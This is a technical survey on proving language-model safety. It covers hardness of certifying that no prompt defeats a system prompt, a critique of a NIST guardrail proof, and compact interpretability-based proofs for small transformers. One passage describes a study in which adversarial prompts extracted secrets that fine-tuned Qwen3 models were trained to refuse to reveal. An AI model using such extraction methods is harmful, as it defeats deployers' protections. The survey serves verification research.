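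Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes VP ≠ VNP as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far", while Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime. Even a proof of P ≠ NP might leave the question about safety proofs open, since NP could still equal coNP.

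The gap between "longer than any polynomial" and vⁿ is also wide. Researchers used to narrow it with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a formula whose parts have at most three variables each. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, and with a computer-checked proof. Feng and Stiller had based one of their lower bounds on the hypothesis, so that bound is no longer supported. Their NP and coNP results don't depend on the hypothesis.

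The refutation is unlikely to speed up verification in practice. OpenAI announced its own algorithm in the same month. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that this algorithm amounts to exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open for a trained model

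NP-completeness and the other classifications describe infinite families of transformers. A trained model with a fixed context length is one member of such a family, and it could have a short safety proof even if NP and coNP differ. The Luhn network, for example, has a quick certificate, although verifying networks of arbitrary design is hard.

Feng and Stiller get somewhat closer to the case of a single model by constructing one fixed transformer for which certification is coNP-complete. Only the beginning of the prompt, which contains a formula, changes from one problem to the next. An attacker adds values for the variables, and the transformer checks them as it generates text, leaking if they satisfy the formula. Developers face a similar question when they write a system prompt and want to know whether any user message could defeat it. The transformer in the proof is idealized and exists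 only on paper, but a language model that can reliably check a formula when told to would presumably be hard to certify for the same reason, at least for formulas of moderate length.

The architecture matters a great deal. Consider a network with one attention head and a fixed last token, which chooses between two outputs according to whether a score f is positive. The score has the form

f = β + (a₁ + … + aₙ) / (b₁ + … + bₙ),

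where aᵢ and bᵢ depend only on the token at position i and the denominator is positive. Multiplying by the denominator shows that f is positive exactly when

(a₁ + βb₁) + … + (aₙ + βbₙ) > 0.

Each token now contributes its own term. If any token may appear at any position, the worst prompt has the worst token at each position, and finding it takes n × v evaluations instead of vⁿ. Feng and Stiller extend this method to networks with additional layers before the head, if those layers combine information only from nearby tokens. The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the neighborhood, so the neighborhoods have to be small.

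This no longer works with two heads, because the score then contains two fractions with different denominators and its terms no longer separate. Exact certification is already coNP-complete in that case, although the proof can require scores extremely close to zero. It is also coNP-complete for two layers with one head each, even when scores keep a reasonable distance from zero. Language models have many heads in each of dozens of layers.

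These theorems depend on networks designed to encode a tiling or a formula, and training might rarely produce such networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters, because these could be easier to verify. They also say the evidence is mixed on whether training finds very succinct transformers.

But trained models do have isolated failures. Feng and Stiller trained versions of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, to memorize fictitious 16-character secrets and then refuse to reveal them. They tested 48 combinations of a secret and a model version, each on all 4,096 prompts from a fixed set of templates. At least one prompt extracted the secret in 30 of the 48 combinations, and at most seven did in 13 of those 30. A random sample of 256 prompts would, on average, miss every leak in 41% of the 30 leaking combinations. Running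 the prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time changed one secret's verdict from safe to leaking.

Hardness in theory often matters less in practice. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers that work well on the problems people care about. So far, there is little evidence of this for transformers. The solver Z3 was slower than plain enumeration even on one of Lee and colleagues' small networks. Tools for verifying ordinary feed-forward networks have improved enough to compete in an annual contest, according to Bergsträßer and colleagues, but they still largely cannot handle transformers. Bollig likewise observes that researchers have done little work on verifying transformers.

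These hardness results apply only to methods that are both sound and complete. A sound method that may answer "don't know" can be fast on every network, but its practical value depends on how often it gives a useful answer. The theorems also don't cover average-case guarantees, which don't have to rule out every bad prompt.

### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that appears to rule out universal guarantees. According to NIST, the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt will make an AI system disregard its rules. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

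*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The adapted theorem concerns statements of the form "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the system's policy forbids. Only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, and each prints at most one forbidden prompt. With infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must therefore be true for infinitely many x.

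Suppose a reliable checker could verify a proof of one of these statements. Then a program could go through all prompts and all proofs in order of length, stop at the first statement that the checker verifies, and print its x. The program consists of a fixed text plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. For large n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits but prints x, which contradicts the statement. So the checker cannot verify any of these statements for large n, although infinitely many of them are true.

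This is a sound argument about how far one can compress a prompt, but it has no bearing on how a model replies to that prompt. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those the policy blocks, so the policy blocks the x in the theorem. His conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy does not follow.

A chatbot that gives the same refusal to every prompt is a counterexample. The theorem applies to it because it blocks infinitely many prompts, but nobody can extract anything harmful from it. Feng and Stiller describe a more useful design, a trusted filter that replaces every reply the oracle flags with a fixed safe reply. No prompt can make the filtered system produce a flagged reply, though it may still leak things the oracle doesn't recognize.

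NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and preparing for the attacks that succeed. This advice has good empirical support, whatever the theorem shows. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

Vassilev's version of the theorem for finite context windows has an additional problem. It allows for the case where short programs can print every forbidden prompt. The statement about program length is then false for all of these prompts, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't verify it. But a correct checker shouldn't verify a false statement. More importantly, a fixed model without randomness has only finitely many prompts, and running it on all of them would prove every true statement about its replies. This is logically possible, although Vassilev points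 out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to do it.

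## Shorter proofs from knowing how the network works

The hardness results don't rule out a short proof for a particular trained network. Someone who works out which algorithm the network carries out can try to prove things about the algorithm instead of running inputs one at a time. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover such algorithms from a network's weights, and Gross and colleagues used it to write compact proofs. The Alignment Research Center, which supported their work, describes its research in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, in the hope of verifying that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations.

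Gross and colleagues' networks learned from examples, as language models do, and their weights are much messier than the Luhn network's simple, purpose-written ones.

### Picking the largest of four numbers

Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The vocabulary size is v = 64, the context length is k = 4, and there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because it was the longest input for which they could run everything. Each network is about the simplest transformer possible, with one layer, one attention head, no feed-forward layer and vectors of 32 entries, for a total of 8,320 weights.

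They trained 151 of these networks from different random starts, each on 384,000 random sequences, or about 2.3% of the domain. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy on the full domain, so a typical network gets about 13,400 sequences wrong. Since no method can prove that a network with errors is always right, the proofs give average-case guarantees.

An attention head scores each token in the sequence, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to average information from the tokens. In these networks, each score depends on the token being scored and on the last token, called the query. This average influences the logits, which are the scores for the possible answers. The last token also influences the logits through a direct path that bypasses the head.

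Gross and colleagues examined one network in detail and found that it attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. When a number goes up by one, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.44, so in the sequence [12, 60, 57, 30], the 60 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 57. Attending to a number then raises that number's own logit more than any other. This copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences contain only numbers that small. The order of the numbers and the direct path have little effect. Summary statistics for all 151 networks fit the same description.

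### The form of the theorem

The theorem states that the share of inputs the network M answers correctly is at least some number b:

(1/vᵏ) · #{t : M(t) = max(t)} ≥ b.

Its proof consists of a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running C on a particular network gives that network's b. The argument is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs. Since the argument covers all weights, they could work out a proof strategy on one network and then run the program on the other 150.

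Proof length doesn't include the effort of finding the proof, even if that takes a researcher months of study. In an interview with Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said that he would first set a limit, such as "at most cubic in the vocabulary size", and then look for the division into cases that captured the most variation within that limit.

Checking every input by brute force gives the network's exact accuracy, and stopping early still gives a lower bound. If the inputs checked so far include correct answers on half of all possible inputs, the accuracy is at least 50%, whatever the network does on the rest. A compact proof has to give a tighter bound than this for the same amount of computation.

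Knowing the mechanism shows which parts of the network need only rough bounds in a proof. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means overwriting the parts that are unimportant according to the explanation, for example with zeros, and seeing whether the network still works. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on the attention scores, average accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. A proof has to assign the neglected parts the most harmful values they could take instead of zeros, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

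The one gap in the proofs is that they don't bound rounding error. Gross and colleagues leave this to future work and expect existing methods to be sufficient.

### From four tokens to three

The number of operations brute force needs grows as vᵏ⁺¹kd, where d is the length of the vectors, and comes to about 2⁴⁷ here. Gross told Filan that this takes a minute or so.

The cubic proof needs only about 2²⁵ operations, or four million times fewer. To see why it works, take a sequence whose largest number is m, consider some wrong answer w, and ignore the small effects of position. Let aᵢ be the attention to the token at position i before the weights are scaled to add up to one, let cᵢ measure how much copying that token favors w over m, and let β be the contribution of the direct path. Then w does at least as well as m exactly when

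a₁(c₁ + β) + … + aₖ(cₖ + β) ≥ 0.

Multiplying by the denominator gives the inequality, as in Feng and Stiller's fast method for one-head networks. Once the last token is fixed, each remaining token contributes a term that doesn't depend on the others.

Suppose the network gets [10, 25, 60, 40] wrong. Either the 10 or the 25 contributes the larger term to the sum. If it is the 25, replacing the 10 with another 25 makes the sum even larger, so the network also gets [25, 25, 60, 40] wrong. If it is the 10, the network also gets [10, 10, 60, 40] wrong. So a network that gets both of these simpler sequences right also gets [10, 25, 60, 40] right.

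A proof can therefore check only sequences with at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the last, and one other. There are at most v³ ways to choose these tokens and up to k possibilities for how often the third one appears. Each case takes about k steps, so the proof takes at most about v³k² steps in total. It handles position by assuming the worst possible order of the tokens. It also calculates the network's internal tables of scores once and reuses them.

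The average bound from this proof is 95.31%, which leaves about 787,000 sequences uncertified. The network probably gets most of them right, since a typical network makes only about 13,400 errors. The proof excludes them because it certifies a sequence only if it can rule out failure on every simpler version. For example, one simpler version of [10, 59, 60, 59] is [59, 59, 60, 59], which is harder for the network. The three 59s in that version together receive about 87% as much attention as the 60, so the margin may be small.

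The guarantee for the other 95.31% of sequences is stronger than an average. The proof works case by case and counts a sequence only after showing that the network gets it right, so the guarantee covers every certified sequence. Running the network on just the 787,000 leftover sequences would then establish its exact behavior on the whole domain, with about a twentieth of the computation that brute force requires. This only works while the leftovers are few enough to run.

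### Proofs that consider only pairs of tokens

To get below v³, a proof can check only pairs of tokens and must use the worst case for everything else. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of these sub-cubic proofs, for a total of 102 strategies including brute force and the cubic proof.

The mechanism suggests which details a proof can drop. Since numbers well below the maximum get little attention, the proof can treat all numbers at least some gap g below the maximum as one case and assume that the most harmful of them is present. If a sequence contains a smaller number that is closer than g to the maximum, the proof counts the sequence as wrong. This can substantially lower the guaranteed accuracy, since 1,024,254 sequences, or 6.1% of the domain, contain the number one below their maximum.

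The proof also has to handle sums whose parts depend on overlapping sets of tokens. Suppose we want a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only look at two variables at a time. Minimizing f and g separately and adding the results gives a valid bound, but it can be very loose because the two minima may occur at different values of y. For example, let f be 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, and let g be 10 or 11 when y = 0 and 0 or 1 when y = 1, depending on z. The true minimum of the sum is 10, but the separate minima add up to 0.

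The "mean+diff" trick moves the average of g over z, written ḡ(y), into the first part:

min(f + g) ≥ min[f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min[g(y, z) − ḡ(y)].

In the example, ḡ is 10.5 when y = 0 and 0.5 when y = 1, so the first minimum is 10.5, the second is −0.5, and the bound is exactly 10. The trick works well when g depends strongly on y and only weakly on z, as several quantities in these networks do. The basic sub-cubic proof gives an average bound of 70.2% with the trick and 34.9% without it, for about the same number of operations.

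Another trick uses the fact that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change which is largest, so only the differences within a row of a table matter. If the table is a product of two matrices A and B, then the largest difference within row r of AB is at most

Σₛ |Aᵣₛ| · (largest difference within row s of B).

This takes much less computation than multiplying out the matrices. Gross and colleagues used it to bound the error from replacing the direct path with a simpler approximation, and proved an accuracy of 63.3%. For the same network and explanation, they could prove an accuracy of only 0.0003%, or about 57 sequences, when they used a bound based only on singular values (numbers that measure how strongly a matrix can stretch a vector).

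| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations | Average bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |

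### Measuring how much a proof explains

The last column of the table gives the unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of values one would still have to look up to know the network's behavior completely if the structure that the proof assumes were exactly right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it has to look up 64 logits for each of the 2²⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof assumes that the network consists of an attention head and a direct path. It needs three 64 × 64 tables, for attention scores, copying and the direct path, and two 64 × 4 tables for the effects of position. These contain 12,800 values in total, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

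Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The part of the network that Gross and colleagues understood least was also hard to compress. They know that the head copies tokens, but not quite how it does so for 64 tokens using vectors of only 32 entries. All their sub-cubic proofs therefore still multiply out the full copying table, which takes on the order of v²d operations.

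The bound also depends on how well an explanation fits the network. Some proofs treat the attention table as if every row were a multiple of a single list of 64 numbers, one for the size of each token. This is nearly true, since the table's largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest. Networks that fit this approximation more closely tended to get better bounds from the same proof, although for one group of strategies the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation. Across different types of proof, the trend reverses, and proofs that use more understanding of the network give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a shorter description of a network usually leaves something out, and the proof must then assume the worst about what is missing.

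### How the savings scale

Gross and colleagues also applied their strategies to 604 networks for longer sequences or larger numbers. They estimated the true accuracy of these networks from samples, because brute force would have required too much computation.

| Task | Possible inputs | Brute force | Cubic proof | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers, 0 to 63 | 2²⁴ | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
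| 5 numbers, 0 to 63 | 2³⁰ | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 numbers, 0 to 63 | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 10 numbers, 0 to 127 | 2⁷⁰ | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 62.2% |
| 20 numbers, 0 to 63 | 2¹²⁰ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes. So even for a trained transformer, a useful bound over a huge domain doesn't require checking every input. However, the bound leaves 11.6% of the domain uncertified, or about 1.5 × 10³⁵ sequences, which is now too many to run through the model one by one.

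With a vocabulary closer to that of a language model, say v = 50,000, there are v⁴ = 6.25 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens. The cubic proof takes v³k² = 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about one for every 3,000 sequences, while brute force would need millions of operations for each sequence. At 1,024 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁸¹² sequences, but the cubic proof takes only 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, which a computer doing a trillion operations per second would finish in about four years.

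The exponent drops from k to 3 only because the task and the network have a special structure. The largest number doesn't depend on how the other numbers combine, so the proof can consider them one at a time. But the right reply to a prompt often depends on many words together. If the correct output depended on the joint effect of 20 tokens, a proof that split the inputs in the same way would need about v²⁰ cases, or 10⁹⁴ for v = 50,000. The argument also needs a single attention head, because with two heads the terms no longer separate. A compact proof for a language model would require finding some other structure to exploit.

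### Modular addition and a feed-forward layer

The networks that pick the largest number have no feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of most language models. These layers, also called MLPs, are harder to summarize because each neuron applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons that adds two numbers modulo 59, like a clock with 59 hours, so 50 + 20 gives 11. They trained it 151 times, each from a different random start.

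Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle. They had also described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but only by running every input. Yip and colleagues worked out what happens in between. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency ω and has its own phase φᵢ, a position on the circle, and the phase of its output is almost exactly 2φᵢ. When the network adds up the neurons' contributions to the logit of an answer c, it approximately calculates the integral

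∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)),

taken once around the circle. The result is largest when c is the correct sum. A school method for estimating an integral is to cover the area under the curve with rectangles, and each neuron here acts as one rectangle. Its height is the value of the curve at φᵢ, and its width comes from the weights.

This explanation lets us bound the error without running the network on any inputs. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half, and show that the slope of the curve for the absolute-value half is never steeper than 2. The rectangle's height at a distance δ from φᵢ is therefore off by at most 2δ. Adding up these errors over all rectangles, plus a small term for the phases that aren't exactly doubled, gives a bound that doesn't depend on a, b or c. A single pass over the neurons therefore covers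 all 59² = 3,481 inputs.

In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bounds for the four main frequencies were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral. These bounds are non-vacuous because they are below 100%, but the actual errors were 3% to 5%, 11 to 16 times smaller than the bounds. The sum is too high where rectangles overlap and too low where they leave gaps. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no way to prove by how much without heavy computation.

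The result also isn't an accuracy bound, because it limits how far the absolute-value part of the MLP is from the ideal integral but doesn't show that the network gives the right answer for any share of inputs. Even the ideal formula is weak for some input pairs, because the network multiplies the integral by |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for those pairs. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons compensate with a weaker signal at twice the main frequency. For practical purposes, brute force had already established accuracy, since the training procedure produced networks that were right on all 3,481 inputs.

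### Group operations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, obtained accuracy bounds for complete networks. Each network has one hidden layer. It takes two rearrangements of five objects, x and y, and has to output x⋆y, the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs.

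Their explanation is that the network approximates an ideal network with a strong symmetry. In the ideal network, the score of a possible answer z depends only on x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x. This expression leaves the objects where they are exactly when z is correct. Any two inputs thus produce the same scores in a different order, and the correct answer always gets the same score. One forward pass of the ideal network is therefore enough to check all 14,400 inputs.

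The proof program builds the ideal network from the real one and calculates how far the ideal network scores the correct answer above any other. For each input, it then bounds how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right. The computation required grows with the square of the number of rearrangements, compared with the cube for brute force.

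Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, whose average accuracy was 100%. They found that the compact proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. The compact proof gave a lower bound on accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The average bound across all 100 was only 50.4%, because the program tended to prove either nearly 100% or nothing.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not match the explanation. For example, some lacked neurons that the symmetry requires. Among the 55% of networks without such visible deviations, the average bound was 91.7%. A wrong explanation makes the distance between the ideal network and the real one large, but it can't lead the program to certify a false bound, because the program always checks that distance.

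An earlier explanation of the same kind of network did much worse, giving a bound of 0% for every network, although experiments that intervened on the network's internals had seemed to support it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results again seemed to support it. They don't take the 0% bounds as strong evidence against the earlier explanation, because their own proof may have been looser than necessary.

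Results like these have changed how people use compact proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as a method for grading explanations by accuracy and simplicity. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks but, because proofs are so hard to get, became a way to measure understanding.

### Attempts on language models

So far, a person has had to write a new mathematical argument for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this step. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the vectors in many layers of a model at once, using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the description were perfect, one could calculate the model's predictions for a text from the active features and skip most of the layers.

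A proof has to bound how wrong the description is. Let εₗ be the largest possible error at layer l, and let Kₗ be the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l).

Bounding the new error takes little compute if the features act separately, but in an MLP several features can affect the same neuron. The proposed proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. The main test model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total at a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty for interactions raised this to 80% but increased its reconstruction error by 20%.

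This gave non-vacuous bounds within single MLP layers, but not for the full model. Much of the difficulty comes from errors that compound from one layer to the next. Gross nevertheless told Filan that he had not yet hit a fundamental obstacle to scaling. Even a successful proof of this type would guarantee only average-case performance on a fixed set of texts, because it bounds the model's loss on a dataset and needs a list of features for every text in it. It would not cover a prompt that an attacker invents later.

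The method also needs features that describe the model faithfully, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that current features are fragile. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. In one set of features for GPT-2, the overlap at the worst layer was 0.27, where 1 would mean identical lists. Some of this fragility may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of such cases.

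Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the difference between a layer of GPT-2 and its interpretable replacement over a region of vectors around a sentence. Retraining one replacement to reduce this bound lowered it by about 90%. But they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest throughout the region. Their verifier also can't yet follow a set of inputs through the entire model, so they built the region at each layer from observed vectors, and it might miss some that other paraphrases would produce. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly certifies claims about small neighborhoods, such as that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token. These results are sound for parts of a model, but even together they don't bound what the model will write.

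The largest language model with a non-vacuous compact bound on any of its parts seems to be TinyStories-Instruct-33M. The largest complete transformer with such a bound on its accuracy appears to be the network that finds the maximum of ten numbers from 0 to 127, with an average bound of 88.2%. If its vectors have 32 entries, like those in the four-number version, it has about 12,600 weights, and TinyStories-Instruct-33M has roughly 2,600 times as many.

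## Why proven bounds weaken as networks get deeper

A compact proof has to assume the worst about every part of the network it leaves unexplained, although in practice the errors from these parts are small and largely cancel. If the proof can't show that they cancel, it has to add or multiply the worst-case errors at each step of the computation, so its bound keeps getting looser. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless noise" and consider it a key obstacle to compact proofs.

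### How worst cases compound

Suppose we have explained most of what a matrix does, and what remains is a table of entries that are each +0.1 or −0.1 in no apparent pattern. To multiply two such remainders, we multiply a row of one by a column of the other, entry by entry, and add up the results. With four entries, this might give

(0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) · (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1) = 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

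A proof that uses only the size of the entries, and not their signs, has to allow for 0.04.

The difference between the worst-case and typical size of an entry in a matrix product grows quickly with the size and number of the matrices. If the matrices have 32 rows and columns, each entry in a product of m matrices is a sum of 32ᵐ⁻¹ terms. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign, so none cancel. With random signs, the sum is typically about as large as one term times the square root of the number of terms.

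| Matrices multiplied | Terms per entry | Typical size | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.057 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.032 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 0.018 | 3.28 |

The typical remainder shrinks with each multiplication while the worst case roughly triples. By the fourth matrix, the bound is 181 times too large.

Bounds can also loosen across layers. In the error formula from the crosscoder proposal, each layer magnifies the earlier error by up to some factor and adds an error of its own. If the factor is 2 and each layer adds 0.01, the bound is 0.07 after three layers and about 41 after twelve. The actual error would grow this fast only if, at every layer, it pointed in the direction that layer magnifies most.

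A proof can avoid some of this weakening by multiplying the matrices and examining the product, though this takes more computation. But in a deep network, nonlinear functions separate the matrices, so no single product is valid for every input.

### Four matrices in one attention head

The networks that pick the largest of four numbers have only one layer, but errors compound even within that layer. A product of four matrices determines how much attention each number gets. The resulting table of scores is very close to a simple pattern in which larger numbers score higher. Its largest singular value is about 7,800, and the next is about 13.

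Gross and colleagues split each of the four matrices into a simple main part and a remainder that looks like noise. Multiplying everything out gives 35 simple products, which they can calculate exactly, and a product of the four remainders. The proof then needs a limit on how far this last product can shift the difference between two numbers' scores.

The true maximum shift is about 2. On the same scale, raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the remainder has little effect on which number gets the most attention. The table below compares proofs that bound the shift using less computation. The third column shows how far the largest number must exceed the others for the proof to show that it gets the most attention, assuming exactly 7 points per step.

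| How the proof bounds the remainder | Possible shift | Lead needed | Sequences with that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 2.0 | 1 | 100% |
| Row-difference trick, partly multiplied out | 5.7 | 1 | 100% |
| Largest singular value of the product | 11.8 | 2 | 93.9% |
| Largest singular value of each matrix | 46.8 | 7 | 67.5% |
| Row-difference trick, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 | 40.3% |
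| Frobenius norm of each matrix | 2,670 | 382 | four equal numbers only |

The two row-difference figures come from one network, and the other shifts are averages over all 151. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so computing it takes little work. But the bound it gives is about six times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63, so the bound is useless for a proof.

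Better mathematics can recover part of the loss. Gross and colleagues proved an average accuracy of 28.4% using only singular values for the attention remainder, and 31.6% by applying the row-difference trick one matrix at a time. A proof that used more computation to multiply some of the matrices together reached 67.5%.

Applying the same shortcut to the direct path left only about 57 sequences certified. These are probably the sequences that repeat a single number from 7 to 63 four times, which give the network no differing numbers to compare.

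However, the remainders have some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries in one network with random values of similar size, the maximum shift averaged 1.31. The actual maximum shift was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. The errors are also larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this is because large maximums in the training data tend to exceed the other numbers by more, so noise does less harm there.

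This evidence comes from four matrices in a single layer, and extending it to deep networks is partly conjecture. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation, or at least none a person could understand, for why errors don't compound across layers. The loose error bounds for the modular addition network are a second example of this difficulty, also within a single layer.

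### What a closer fit is worth

Networks that match the explanation more closely get better bounds from the same proof, but the gain is small. For the group of proofs with the clearest trend, Gross and colleagues' fitted line is

proved accuracy / true accuracy = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44.

The ratio is the attention table's first singular value divided by its second. The line predicts 56% for an average network, and a change of one standard deviation in the ratio (130) shifts that prediction by only 2.6 percentage points. The choice of bounding method mattered far more than these differences between networks.

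### Must a short explanation exist?

The errors seem to cancel because the entries behave like independent random numbers, but this explanation isn't a proof. The weights are fixed, and other weights could look just as random yet produce errors that add up. There might still be another short argument that uses the particular weights.

In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes a precise conjecture about when such arguments exist. The conjecture starts from mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π, but if 3 made up 11% of them, mathematicians would expect an explanation.

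ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input and 3n output bits. The property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs like a random permutation, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We would expect about a million such cases, and the probability of none is roughly e^(−2²⁰), or 10^−455,391. Some circuits do have none, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

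According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads a circuit and an advice string π, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice is supposed to point out the structure that makes the property possible. For the bit-flipping circuit, it could be a note that each output bit is the opposite of the matching input bit.

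P(C) resembles a safety specification because it is the statement that no input of a certain kind leads to an output of a forbidden kind. It covers 2²ⁿ inputs, which soon become too many to run as n grows. If the conjecture is true, every circuit C that satisfies P(C) has some structure that a short string can identify, however complicated the circuit looks.

That would still fall short of a guarantee, because V need not be sound (it may accept circuits that lack the property). ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ different cases then matter, so the property holds by chance about 37% of the time. V has to accept every such circuit where the property holds, and it may be unable to tell these from the ones where it fails.

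V is deliberately required to reject only 99% of random circuits, rather than every circuit without the property. Any logical formula on n bits can be turned into a reversible circuit that copies its input but flips the last n bits whenever the formula is false for the first n. An input that ends in n zeros then gives an output that ends in n zeros only if the formula is true for the first n bits, so the circuit has the property exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, its advice strings would be short proofs of unsatisfiability and NP would equal coNP, which ARC doesn't believe.

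### The case for and against the conjecture

The main argument for the conjecture is that large circuits can't plausibly have the property by chance. ARC suggests a distribution of random circuits with n² layers of n gates each. For n = 20, there are at most about 10^69,612 such circuits, and each has a 10^−455,391 chance of having the property by accident, so we shouldn't expect even one to have it. Any circuit with the property therefore probably has some special structure, but this doesn't show that a short string can describe that structure.

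Small cases also provide some modest evidence. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC researchers report that they sampled small circuits with the property and found an obvious reason for it in each. They had also proved a similar principle for graphs with surprisingly many triangles, which Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended to other polygons and to a matrix quantity called the permanent. ARC moved on to circuits because the principle was true in these cases for fairly uninteresting reasons.

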